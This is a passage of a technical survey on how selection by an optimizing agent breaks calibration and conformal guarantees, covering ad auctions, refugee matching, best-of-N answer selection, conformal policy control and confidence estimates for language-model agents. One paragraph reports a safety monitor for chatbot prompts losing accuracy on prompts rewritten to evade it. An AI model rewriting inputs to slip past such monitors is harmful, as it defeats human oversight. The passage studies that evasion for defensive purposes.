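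Dividing by *q* and rearranging gives

E[R | selected] = E[R] + Cov(R, A) / q

The average error among selected candidates equals the average error among all candidates plus the covariance between error and selection divided by the selection rate.

In the paper's example, 1,000 candidates each have a stated 10 percent probability of success and 100 of them succeed, so the average residual is zero. The agent selects 200 candidates, of which 40 succeed. The covariance between selection and the residual is (40 − 0.1 × 200)/1,000 = 0.02. Dividing this by the selection rate of 0.2 gives an error of 0.10, because the selected candidates succeed 20 percent of the time rather than the stated 10 percent.

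The identity also explains why the coding agent was calibrated on the ten commands as a whole but not on the undocumented ones. The agent gave five commands an 80 percent chance of success, and only the undocumented one failed. A policy that runs only undocumented commands selects one of those five. The covariance is −0.16 and the selection rate is 0.2, so the error is −0.8, equal in size to the stated probability.

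### When calibration carries over

If the score is calibrated before selection, E[R] is zero at every stated probability. The selected candidates are then calibrated exactly when the covariance is also zero at every stated probability, which means that selection is uncorrelated with success among candidates with the same score.

Calibration survives selection if the agent selects using only the score *S*, perhaps with some unrelated randomness. For example, a calibrated agent that runs all commands with a stated chance of success of at least 80 percent, and no others, stays calibrated on the commands it runs. Calibration also survives if *S* is the correct probability of success given all the information the agent uses to select, however the agent uses that information.

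Calibration generally fails if the agent selects on information about the outcome that the score doesn't contain. Suppose the coding agent estimates a script's chance of success from its name, then reads the script before deciding whether to run it. It will reject some faulty scripts, so the ones it runs succeed more often than it estimated. If it instead prefers scripts that look fast, and fast scripts tend to skip safety checks, the ones it runs succeed less often than it estimated.

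An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate need not be disappointed if its estimates are calibrated, meaning that the true values of options with the same estimate average out to that estimate. The optimizer's curse affects estimates that are unbiased, which means that the estimates for each option average out to its true value. In the earlier example with 100 actions, the shrunk estimates were calibrated, and the agent that picked the highest one expected 0.70 and got 0.70.

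These results assume perfect calibration. Even selection by score alone can concentrate any calibration error that exists. Suppose a predictor is calibrated on 99 percent of inputs, but on the 1 percent with the highest scores it predicts 95 percent when the true rate is 75 percent. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.002 across all inputs, but 0.20 for an agent that acts only on those top scores.

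If an agent selects a share s of all candidates by score alone, each score can be at most 1/s times as common among the selected candidates as among all candidates. The expected calibration error (ECE) on the selected candidates is therefore at most the ECE on all candidates divided by s, provided each bin holds a single score. For a very selective agent, this limit is useful only if the ECE on all candidates is very small.

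### Calibration in an advertising auction

Somani and colleagues measured the effect of selection in a large commercial advertising platform. A model estimates how likely an ad is to be relevant to a search. Filters then remove many ads, and the rest enter an auction in which the model's estimates help decide which ads users see. The researchers judged relevance by fixed criteria instead of clicks, so they could measure calibration even for ads nobody saw.

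Before the filters, the model's expected calibration error was 1.56 percentage points in one region and 1.85 in another. Among the ads that passed the filters, it was 7.84 and 8.09, although the model hadn't changed. The highest scores were 6 to 24 percentage points too high.

On average, the scores of the remaining ads were 7.3 points too high in one region and 7.8 in the other. The researchers split this error into the error present before filtering, the effect of a changed mix of scores, and the covariance term. The covariance term accounted for 7.5 and 7.0 points, and each of the other two came to less than 1 point. The filters kept ads that were less relevant than others with the same score. Better calibration at the model's output couldn't have fixed this, because the scores were already close to calibrated there.

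The researchers instead fitted a correction to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters in an earlier week. In a 20-day randomized test, the correction reduced the ECE before the auction to 314 and 234 basis points. The platform showed 3.1 and 9.2 percent fewer ads, the click rate rose by 1.0 and 2.0 percent, and revenue didn't change measurably.

Such a correction is valid only for the selection rule that produced its data. McMahan and Muralidharan showed in 2012 that recalibrating on the ads that win an auction can cycle without settling, because each recalibration changes which ads win. Correcting before the auction weakens this feedback but doesn't remove it, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting the correction regularly.

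They also tested the effect of extra information directly, using public advertising data. One model estimated the probability of a click, and a second model, which predicted purchases, selected 10 percent of the cases. When both models had the same inputs, selection shifted the average error by 39 to 81 basis points. When the second model had inputs that the click model lacked, the average error shifted up by 680 basis points if it selected likely purchases and down by 770 if it selected unlikely ones.

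The direction in which selection shifts the error isn't always so easy to guess. In a second dataset, on video recommendations, favouring high predictions shifted the error the same way as favouring low ones. An agent therefore needs outcomes from the cases it selects, and can't correct for its own selection just by lowering all its probabilities.

### Optimizing into rare inputs

Calibration can also fail because an optimizer selects inputs that were rare in the calibration data. The predictor may have been badly wrong about these inputs all along, but they counted little in the average.

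*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple case in which a planner picks a number *t* between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at *t* = 0 to 1 at *t* = 0.95, then drops to 0 at *t* = 1. The planner has unlimited data, spread evenly over the range, and fits a straight line through the origin.

The best such line has a slope of (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975. Its mean squared error is 0.05 × 3.95/12, or about 0.016, so it looks accurate. But the line always rises, so the planner picks *t* = 1, predicts an outcome of 0.975 and gets 0. Picking *t* at random would have given 0.5 on average.

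Bastani and colleagues call such a model well calibrated because it is so accurate. But if we treat the outcomes as success rates, its predictions are off by 0.058 on average. This average error shrinks towards zero as the peak moves towards 1, while the error at the planner's choice grows towards 1.

The covariance term does not contribute to this failure. Each *t* has its own prediction, so the planner selects by score alone, and all of the error at *t* = 1 existed before the planner chose that point. The limit on ECE does not prevent the failure either, because the planner selects a single point, whose share of the data is zero.

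Testing the choice on separate data with a newly fitted model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the new model would be the same line. Using a model that could represent the truth isn't enough either. In a second example, a personal trait *x*, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds *x* to a refugee's outcome in either of two towns. Almost all past refugees went to town B, so the data contain very little information about town A.

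Ridge regression, which penalizes one large coefficient more than several small ones, splits the effect equally between the trait itself and having the trait in town B. Its predictions for B are correct, but for A it predicts *x*/2 instead of *x*. It therefore recommends A for everyone with a negative *x*, because it predicts that the trait does only half as much harm there. The predicted gain is about 0.20 per person, but the true gain is zero. A second model trained on separate data would split the effect in the same way and confirm the false gain.

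### False gains in refugee matching

Governments and resettlement agencies face a larger version of this problem when they assign refugees to cities. Two research teams trained models on past placements and estimated that better assignments would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. Both teams used model predictions to evaluate the new assignments.

Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar setting in which a refugee's chance of finding work depended half on personal characteristics and half on location, with no interaction between them. Because every location was full, reassigning people could change who found work but not the expected number who did. They trained models on 33,000 simulated past refugees, then assigned 1,000 new ones across 43 locations to maximize predicted employment.

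Boosted decision trees, the kind of model one of the earlier teams had used, predicted a gain of about 60 percent when the true gain was zero. Two other kinds of model overestimated the gain by less, though Bastani and colleagues report that these did worse in other versions of the simulation. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced the false gain for the boosted trees, but it remained large.

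Inverse-probability weighting was unbiased, but with 43 locations, few past placements matched the new assignment, so its estimates were too noisy to be useful. An evaluator with a moderate amount of data may have to choose between a precise but wrong estimate and an unbiased but inconclusive one.

The simulation shows only that this way of evaluating assignment methods can produce estimates of large gains where there are none, not that the real methods fail. One of the earlier teams has since developed estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions. But using a model's predictions to evaluate decisions is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model and used it to improve a decision. Of these, 53 also used a model's predictions to measure the improvement, and seven cited good calibration as a justification.

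### Picking the best of many answers

Language-model systems often generate several answers to a problem and return the one with the highest score from a verifier, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct. This doesn't preserve calibration, because the candidates all answer the same problem, even though it looks like selection by score alone, which should preserve it.

Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard. An answer to an easy problem has a 90 percent chance of scoring 0.9, and 94 percent of the easy-problem answers with that score are correct. An answer to a hard problem has only a 10 percent chance of scoring 0.9, and 54 percent of those are correct. All other answers get a low score. Across both kinds of problem, 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90 percent of answers that score 0.9 are correct, so that score is calibrated.

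Now the system generates 32 answers to each problem and returns one with the highest score. Even on a hard problem, at least one answer scores 0.9 about 97 percent of the time. Hard problems therefore supply nearly half of the returned answers that score 0.9, instead of a tenth, and only 74 percent of all returned answers with that score are correct. The other answers' scores help show how hard the problem is, but the winning score doesn't reflect that information.

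*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with a real verifier. When the verifier gave single answers a confidence of 80 to 90 percent, 92 percent were correct. Among answers in the same confidence range that had won against 31 others, 78 percent were correct. The other candidates' scores did indicate difficulty. Answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct 76 percent of the time when the other candidates scored low, and 98 percent of the time when they scored high.

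With 16 candidates, the selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier, even after ordinary calibration on single answers. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

As in the advertising case, calibrating on the selected answers helped. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a correction that also used the number of candidates and their average score. They tested corrections of this kind in 184 settings, some of which involved sending uncertain questions to a slower method instead of picking among answers. The largest gap fell from 20.5 percentage points to 2.7. On datasets not used to fit the correction, overconfidence of up to 6.1 points remained.

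Selection can also undermine a threshold that comes with a guarantee. In Balaji (2026), *Certified by Abstention*, a system accepts answers that score above a threshold. It uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that, with at least 90 percent probability, the share of wrong answers among those it accepts stays within a target. If the examples don't support any threshold, it accepts nothing.

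Balaji set thresholds on single answers and then applied them to the best of 32 answers, using two verifiers for each of two language models. In three of the four cases, the error rate among accepted answers rose from below the target to between 12 and 52 percent above it. In the worst case, it rose from about 9 percent to 15 percent, with a target of 10 percent. In the fourth case, it barely changed.

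The overall failure rate still looked acceptable, because the system found a usable threshold in only 3 to 14 percent of runs and accepted nothing in the rest. Balaji proves that this kind of guarantee only caps the chance that an issued threshold is bad at the permitted failure rate divided by the chance of issuing a threshold. With a permitted rate of 10 percent and a threshold issued in 14 percent of runs, as many as 71 percent of the issued thresholds could be bad. Setting thresholds using selected answers restored the guarantee, but in three of the four cases the system then accepted at most 0.5 percent of answers.

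In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) predicted that selection by itself would improve calibration rather than harm it. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Picking the best of 32 answers reduced the score from about 0.55 to 0.27 on 100 tasks, and the score also improved with two other models.

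The prediction held, but the selection rule had access to the correct answers and picked the candidate whose confidence best matched its outcome. It therefore selected on the residual in the identity, which an agent can't do before it acts. The Brier score also improves when answers become more accurate, so the change doesn't reflect calibration alone. In a control without access to the correct answers, the rule favoured extreme confidence, and the Brier score was 0.60, worse than for single answers. The experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the overconfidence that Zhuang and colleagues found.

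### Decision calibration and multicalibration

A correction fitted to selected cases works only for the selection rule that produced them, so an agent that changes its policy needs a new correction. Two stronger standards require calibration under many selection rules at once.

Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires the predictions to be right on average over the cases in which a decision rule takes each action. For a yes-or-no outcome, the condition for every action *a* is

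E[Y − S | the rule takes a] = 0

With more than two possible outcomes, the same condition applies to each outcome's probability. Someone who knows the payoff of every action under every outcome can then correctly calculate the rule's average payoff. The condition covers a chosen set of rules that act on the predictions alone, and it gives no assurance about a rule that uses other information.

Full calibration is much harder to check than decision calibration because it concerns every distribution a predictor might state. Simeone notes that sorting predictions into bins is impractical beyond a few dimensions. If we round probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible distributions over two outcomes, 1,001 over five and 92,378 over ten. Decision calibration with ten outcomes and three actions involves only 30 averages for each rule.

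Zhao and colleagues considered forecasts of events that the action doesn't affect, such as tomorrow's weather. For an agent that predicts the results of its own actions, *S* must be its prediction for the action it takes, and *Y* must be the outcome of that action. Outcome feedback supplies these pairs for the current policy. To check a new policy in advance, the agent needs records in which the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take in the same situations. It can then reweight those records by the likelihood ratio.

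Estimating an action's average error to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 outcomes of that action. If the policy takes the action 1 percent of the time, collecting those outcomes takes about 40,000 decisions. Errors can also cancel within an action, for example if the agent is overconfident about a command on one kind of computer and underconfident about it on another.

Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within every group in a large collection, at every stated probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to protect groups of people from predictions that are calibrated only for the population as a whole. Rothblum and Yona point out in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) that multicalibration prevents a group from being worse off than if nobody used the predictor.

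For an agent, a group can be the set of situations in which some policy would take a given action. If the collection of groups includes that set for every policy the agent might adopt, the covariance term is zero for all of them, and the agent can switch policies without losing calibration. The groups must be definable from information available when the predictor is trained. If a policy reacts to other information, the set of situations it selects may not be in the collection.

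The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, because one labelled example can count towards every group it belongs to. Suppose we check ten score bins in each group and want to estimate the average error in every bin to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence that all the estimates are that accurate. A standard bound then requires about 1,200 examples per bin for one group and about 4,000 for a million groups. Rare inputs increase the total much more. If a bin contains one input in 10,000, collecting 4,000 examples of it takes about 40 million labelled inputs. Multicalibration can therefore protect against selection based on known information, but it offers little protection against an optimizer that selects inputs almost absent from the data.

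The calculation also assumes that the predictor and the groups are fixed before the data is collected. If the agent picks its inputs after learning from that data, it needs other methods, such as conformal prediction adapted to feedback.

Some calibration error will remain, but a decision rule can allow for it. Rothblum and Yona consider a treatment whose benefit to a sick patient is 19 times its harm to a healthy one, so it is worthwhile if the risk of illness is above 5 percent. A perfectly calibrated prediction of 4 percent would mean no treatment. But if the prediction could be off by 10 points, the true risk is between 0 and 14 percent, and treatment is the safer choice because its worst-case loss is smaller. If the harm to a healthy patient counts as 1, treating at a risk of 0 loses 1, while failing to treat at a risk of 14 percent loses 0.14 × 19 − 0.86 = 1.8.

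If the prediction could be off by only 3 points, the same calculation gives a possible loss of 0.8 from treating and 0.4 from not treating, so the doctor shouldn't treat. Rothblum and Yona derive the threshold that minimizes the largest possible loss of this kind over all predictors within a given calibration error. Their threshold depends on that error, which has to be accurate for the population in which the decisions are made. The error measured on typical inputs may be far smaller than the error on the inputs an agent selects.

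## Prediction sets and risk limits for inputs an agent chooses

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, adds a set of possible outcomes to each prediction without changing the predictor. The set contains the true outcome with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the predictor is poor. In the method's original form, this guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the data used to set the size of the sets, and an agent that picks its own inputs breaks that condition.

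### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the coding agent predicts how long a command will take. It calculates how far off its predictions were on 99 calibration runs, which it didn't use to train its predictor, and uses the 90th smallest error as a margin. If the margin is 12 seconds and the agent predicts 40 seconds for a new command, the prediction set runs from 28 to 52 seconds.

This set contains the true time with at least 90 percent probability if the 99 old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 runs is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With 90 percent probability it is among the 90 smallest, and therefore no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error.

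The argument requires no assumptions about the predictor or the distribution of running times, whereas bandit confidence bounds require a correct model class. A bad predictor only makes the sets wider. But suppose the calibration runs are mostly ordinary commands, and the agent picks an undocumented script because its predicted time is unusually short. The script's error is then more likely to be large than the errors of the other 99 runs, so its rank is no longer equally likely to be any value from 1 to 100.

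In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested conformal sets using 1,503 noise recordings from aircraft wing sections. With a 90 percent target, the sets covered 90.2 percent of ordinary test cases, but 82.2 percent after the researchers changed the mix of test inputs.

### Reweighting the calibration data, and what it costs

Their correction weights each calibration point by the likelihood ratio between the new distribution of inputs and the old one. The new input also gets a weight, but its error is unknown, so the method treats that error as infinite. The margin is then the smallest error such that points with errors no larger than it hold at least 90 percent of the total weight.

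In the wing-section test, this correction brought average coverage back to 90.8 percent. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it did without a shift, because uneven weights reduce the effective number of points. The correction assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so that a given input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

The table shows the price for an agent with 99 calibration points of weight 1 and a target of 90 percent.

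| Weight of the new input | Its share of the total weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest error |
| 11 | 10.0% | Largest error |
| 20 | 16.8% | Infinite |

At a weight of 20, the new input accounts for 20/119 of the total weight, which exceeds the permitted 10 percent. The calibration points make up only 83 percent, so no finite margin reaches 90 percent and the set must contain every possible outcome. A finite set would require at least 180 calibration points of weight 1.

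Weights this large arise easily. If the old policy ran the script 0.1 percent of the time and the new one runs it 2 percent of the time, the script has a weight of 20. There is a 91 percent chance that 99 runs under the old policy never include the script. For actions the old policy rarely took, the method can return an infinite set, which guarantees nothing about the outcome.

### Feedback covariate shift in protein design

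Tibshirani and colleagues' weights are valid if the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. An agent that uses that data to choose new inputs violates this condition too, because the inputs depend on the data as well as having a different distribution from it. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this situation feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*.

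The main example is protein design. An engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to propose new proteins with high predicted fitness, such as brightness. To find the weight of an old protein, the method replaces it in the training data with the new protein, gives the new protein a candidate fitness value and retrains the model. The weight is the probability that the design procedure would then propose the old protein, divided by that protein's original sampling probability.

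In general this means retraining the model for every data point and every candidate value, although some models, including ridge regression, allow a shortcut. With plenty of data, an engineer can instead train the model on one part of the data and calibrate on another. Once the model is fixed, the distribution of proposals does not depend on the calibration part, so the simpler weights are valid again.

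Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness was already known. They trained models on 96 to 384 variants and aimed for 90 percent coverage. For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the target and never exceeded 92.4 percent, so the prediction sets weren't much wider than necessary. But when the design procedure strongly favored variants with high predicted brightness and the models had little training data, many sets spanned the whole range of brightness.

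The prediction sets also helped identify when the procedure was too aggressive, which an engineer could not have seen from the predictions alone. For red brightness, the model's predictions kept rising as the procedure became more aggressive, but beyond a moderate setting, the sets were less and less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of an existing protein.

In a larger test, on virus shells for gene therapy, coverage was very close to 90 percent at all seven levels of aggressiveness. At the highest level, more than 17 percent of the proposed proteins received an infinite set. If those sets contained every outcome, the finite sets contained the truth only about 88 percent of the time. The guarantee averages over both kinds, so uninformative infinite sets can make up for misses among the finite ones.

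### Many rounds of self-chosen data

Most agents choose inputs repeatedly. Bayesian optimization does this by fitting a model, testing the most promising input and repeating. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) adds conformal sets to this process. In the paper's introductory example, all eight starting measurements lie in one corner of the search area, and an ordinary upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks its next test far from all of them. The conformal version tolerates a miss rate of about 35 percent and picks a test in the region where its prediction sets can still meet that limit.

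In many of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, the method significantly improved coverage on the inputs it chose without slowing the search. But its guarantee required the earlier data to be independent draws from one distribution, and after the first round the optimizer has chosen some of that data. The researchers acknowledged that the guarantee therefore didn't apply.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap in theory. Its method ignores the order of the data points, including the new one, and calculates the probability that each came last. It uses these probabilities as the weights. For 100 exchangeable points, each weight is 1/100, which gives ordinary conformal prediction.

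For an agent, the probability of a particular order is the product of the probability that the agent selects each input, given what it had seen so far, and the probability of each outcome, given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same in every order, so they cancel when orders are compared, and the agent needs to know only its own selection probabilities.

The exact weights are hard to compute because there are so many possible orders. With 32 starting points and five rounds, the calculation involves on the order of 52 million terms. An approximation that uses only the last two rounds reduces this to about 1,300, but the guarantee strictly covers only the exact weights.

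In tests, the approximation kept coverage at or above the target through five rounds of protein design, while a method that accounted for only one round of feedback fell below the target in rounds two to four. Versions that accounted for three or more rounds also maintained coverage over ten rounds of design with a neural network, and a three-round version did so over 70 rounds of active learning. Some of the neural network's prediction sets were infinite. In a further experiment, Prinster and colleagues limited how far the agent's selection probabilities could shift, and the sets stayed finite without losing coverage.

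### Why an agent can't simply pick the policy that looks safe

That result suggests adjusting the policy as well as the sets. An agent could calculate prediction sets or failure rates for several candidate policies and adopt the best one that appears to stay within a risk limit. But the earlier guarantees assume that the choice of policy doesn't depend on the sets. An agent that uses the sets to choose tends to pick a policy whose risk the calibration data happen to understate.

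The optimizer's curse also applies to safety estimates. Suppose the limit is a 10 percent failure rate, and each of 20 candidate policies has a true failure rate of 15 percent. The agent tests each policy on a separate set of 100 runs. A given policy has about a 10 percent chance of failing ten times or fewer, so there is an 88 percent chance that at least one appears to meet the limit.

### Conformal policy control

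Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be within the limit, and an optimized policy π, whose risk is unknown. It interpolates between them by capping the likelihood ratio π/π₀ at a value β:

π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), β·π₀(a))

where the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Say the coding agent's safe policy runs the ordinary command 90 percent of the time and the script 10 percent, while its optimized policy runs them 20 and 80 percent of the time. The ordinary command really fails in 2 percent of runs and the script in 20 percent.

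| Cap β | Chance of running the script | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% (safe policy) | 3.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 8.0% |
| 1.6 | 44% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 80% (optimized policy) | 16.4% |

With a limit of 10 percent, the ideal cap is 1.6. The agent doesn't know the true failure rates, so it has to find a cap using data from the safe policy. For each candidate value of β, it reweights those data by the likelihood ratio between the capped policy and the safe one, and checks whether

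Σ w̃ᵢℓᵢ + w̃_max·B ≤ α

Here ℓᵢ is the loss in run *i* (1 for a failure and 0 for a success), *B* is the largest possible loss and α is the risk limit. The weights w̃ add up to 1, and w̃_max is the largest weight the next action could have. The formula therefore assumes that the next action will fail and have this largest weight.

If the data contain 450 ordinary runs with 9 failures and 50 script runs with 10 failures, the highest cap that passes is about 1.36. The agent then runs the script 40 percent of the time, a little less than the 44 percent the true rates would allow.

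The agent searches upwards from the smallest cap and stops before the first one that fails the check, so every cap smaller than the chosen one has also passed. Conformal risk control, the earlier method this builds on, assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. That assumption can fail for policies, because capping the ratio and rescaling can make a risky action more probable than it is under either the safe or the optimized policy. This can happen if both policies take that action equally often but otherwise prefer different actions. The cap then reduces the probability of other actions, and rescaling raises the risky one's share.

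The agent can choose its actions by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀(a)/π(a)), and draws again if it rejects it. In the example, it accepts every ordinary command but only 17 percent of the scripts, and needs about three draws per action. The method works even when there are too many possible actions to list, as with texts or proteins. Changing the risk limit requires a new cap but no retraining.

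The guarantee has a small extra term. The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration point were different. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8 percent. As in the 2024 method, exact weights are too expensive to compute. The researchers treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, and the theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

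A capped agent can still drift towards unpredictable actions, but the cap also limits how much worse its predictions can get. In the example, no action is more than 4.04 times as probable under the capped policy as under the safe one, so the world model's average error can be at most 4.04 times what it was under the safe policy. Prediction intervals that miss 5 percent of outcomes under the safe policy can miss at most about 20 percent under the capped one.

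### What the experiments found

The paper's three main experiments cover medical answers, active learning and the design of protein-like sequences. The medical experiment tests the extended version of conformal risk control without a policy. The researchers took GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to health questions and removed every claim whose confidence score was below a threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share if it removes true claims faster than false ones, so standard conformal risk control doesn't apply. The extended version kept the average share at or below every target from 0.5 to 10 percent, and retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives.

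In the active-learning experiment, a learner chose training examples from three datasets, on robot arms, wing noise and medical spending. The researchers marked each example as allowed or forbidden, and forbade most of the unusual ones, which a learner that seeks uncertainty tends to choose. Policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20 percent limit while the model's test error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without control, possibly because forbidden examples also had noisier labels.

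In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design. Some sequences were infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce, and earned no score. Without control, more than 80 percent of the model's proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control limited the share of infeasible proposals, and the scores still improved. With limits above 60 percent, the controlled model did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

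Moderate risk control can thus improve performance when a violation also wastes a trial. But a limit that lets more than 60 percent of proposals fail is very loose, so this result doesn't show that strict limits leave performance unharmed. A supplementary test with a 40 percent limit gave a similar result. A standard method for constrained Bayesian optimization exceeded the limit at all three settings the researchers tried, while the same method with policy control stayed below it and earned as much reward or slightly more.

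### What the guarantee assumes

Policy control requires the probability of each action under both policies. A language model provides the probability of any text it writes, but the probability that it runs a certain command is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to that command, which is much harder to calculate. An optimizer that takes the highest-scoring input has no explicit probabilities. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the probability ratios in such cases, but the exact guarantee no longer holds if the estimates are wrong.

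The situations the agent meets must also keep the same distribution, and an action must keep the same chance of causing harm in a given situation. A coding agent that reorganizes a project changes the situations it will meet later, so even its own earlier actions can violate the first condition.

The policies must overlap, meaning that any action possible under one is possible under the others. Mixing a small share of the safe policy and the optimized policy into each other would formally ensure this. But if the safe policy takes an action once in a million runs, its data will almost certainly contain no examples of it, so the cap has to keep that action rare.

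The guarantee is an average over situations and over possible calibration datasets. If a tenth of an agent's tasks are unusual, it could meet a 10 percent failure limit while failing in 1 percent of routine tasks and 91 percent of unusual ones. An average guarantee is acceptable if failures are minor and the operator cares about the total, but it offers little protection against a single irreversible accident.

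### Agents that never see the outcomes of their predictions

Recalibration on selected items and most online conformal methods need to know how the agent's predictions turned out. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't. In each round, the learner either issues a prediction set and never finds out whether it was right, or issues no prediction and asks for the correct label. For example, an automatic safety monitor might classify most chatbot requests and pass a few to a human expert.

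The learner chooses among several thresholds that determine how many labels a set includes. In each round, it requests the correct label with a small probability. Each answer shows how every threshold would have done in that round, and inverse-probability weighting turns these occasional answers into an unbiased running score for each threshold. Thresholds score higher when their sets contain the correct label, and tight thresholds gain more. The learner then picks high-scoring thresholds more often.

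With *K* thresholds and *T* rounds, the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3)

where β is now a coverage setting that the user chooses. The learner asks for a label in a fraction 1/T^(1/3) of rounds, and the formula counts each of those rounds as a miss. With six thresholds and β = 0.9, the guaranteed coverage is 73 percent over 10,000 rounds, with labels for about 460 of them. Over a million rounds it is 86 percent, with labels for 1 percent.

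Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The monitor's accuracy was 79 percent on ordinary prompts but only 59 percent on versions rewritten to evade it. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the prediction sets for the rewritten prompts achieved 72 percent coverage with about three labels each, well above the 48 percent that the formula guarantees. An established method that receives the correct label after every prediction achieved similar coverage with somewhat smaller sets.

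The method doesn't need likelihood ratios or a stable environment, and its guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm picks the inputs. But the whole sequence of inputs and labels has to be fixed in advance, so it can't depend on what the learner does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent whose commands determine what it will face next. Conformal policy control doesn't cover such an agent either, because it assumes that the distribution of situations the agent meets stays the same.

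## How well language-model agents judge their own actions

Most methods described so far need a number for the agent's uncertainty. A language model produces text, so developers have to derive that number from the text or from how the model generates it.

### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to find out how an agent judges its own actions is to have it add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer at each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that this number should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The agent could instead be asked whether the current step is correct, but that question often has no clear answer because a long task usually allows several reasonable next steps.

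A second way to estimate a model's uncertainty uses its token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Using these probabilities takes no extra computation, but the providers of many leading models don't release them. The probabilities also depend on wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when it is certain of the answer.

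Developers can also generate several answers and measure how well they agree. This takes a lot of compute for agents, because ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 generations. Repeating a whole run can be impossible. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that if a run deletes a file, a second run starts without it.

The fourth way is to train a separate calibrator on past runs whose outcomes are known. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call theirs Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It turns the token probabilities of a complete run into 48 features, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it fluctuated within a step and how many steps the run took. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success from these features. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs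 are expensive, and in their tests with 100 to 400 runs, neural networks gave less stable results.

On HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, the calibrator reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031. It improved the ranking of runs much less, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.64 on HLE and from 0.59 to 0.71 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The calibrator therefore estimated how often the agent fails, but on HLE it barely distinguished the runs that would fail from those that would succeed. Like any correction fitted to past cases, it may also stop working if the agent's policy changes. However, Zhang and colleagues report that a version trained on several datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods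 they compared on a benchmark outside its training data.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence and two measures based on token probabilities, using two language models on two kinds of simulated customer-service task. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, so in many cases the measures were barely better than guessing.

### Uncertainty about actions and about responses

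One reason for these weak results is that an agent's own choices are only part of what can go wrong. Oh and colleagues divide the uncertainty of a run into separate terms:

U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action | history) + U(response | action, history)]

If *U* is entropy, this follows from the chain rule of probability. The first term is the uncertainty about what the user asks for. The sum adds, for each step, the uncertainty about what the agent will do and about what a tool or user will send back.

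The two terms in the sum can differ greatly. Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to pick either of two commands that both work. Its action has an entropy of 1 bit, although success is certain. If it always runs the undocumented script, its action has an entropy of 0, although it may have no idea what the script will do. An agent's token probabilities for its command measure only its uncertainty about which command it will run.

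One could estimate the second kind of uncertainty by having the agent's model assign probabilities to the response. This uses the model as a world model, and its probabilities may be wrong. In Oh and colleagues' tests, a second language model with its own instructions played the customer. The agent's model gave the customer's messages markedly different probabilities than the model that wrote them did.

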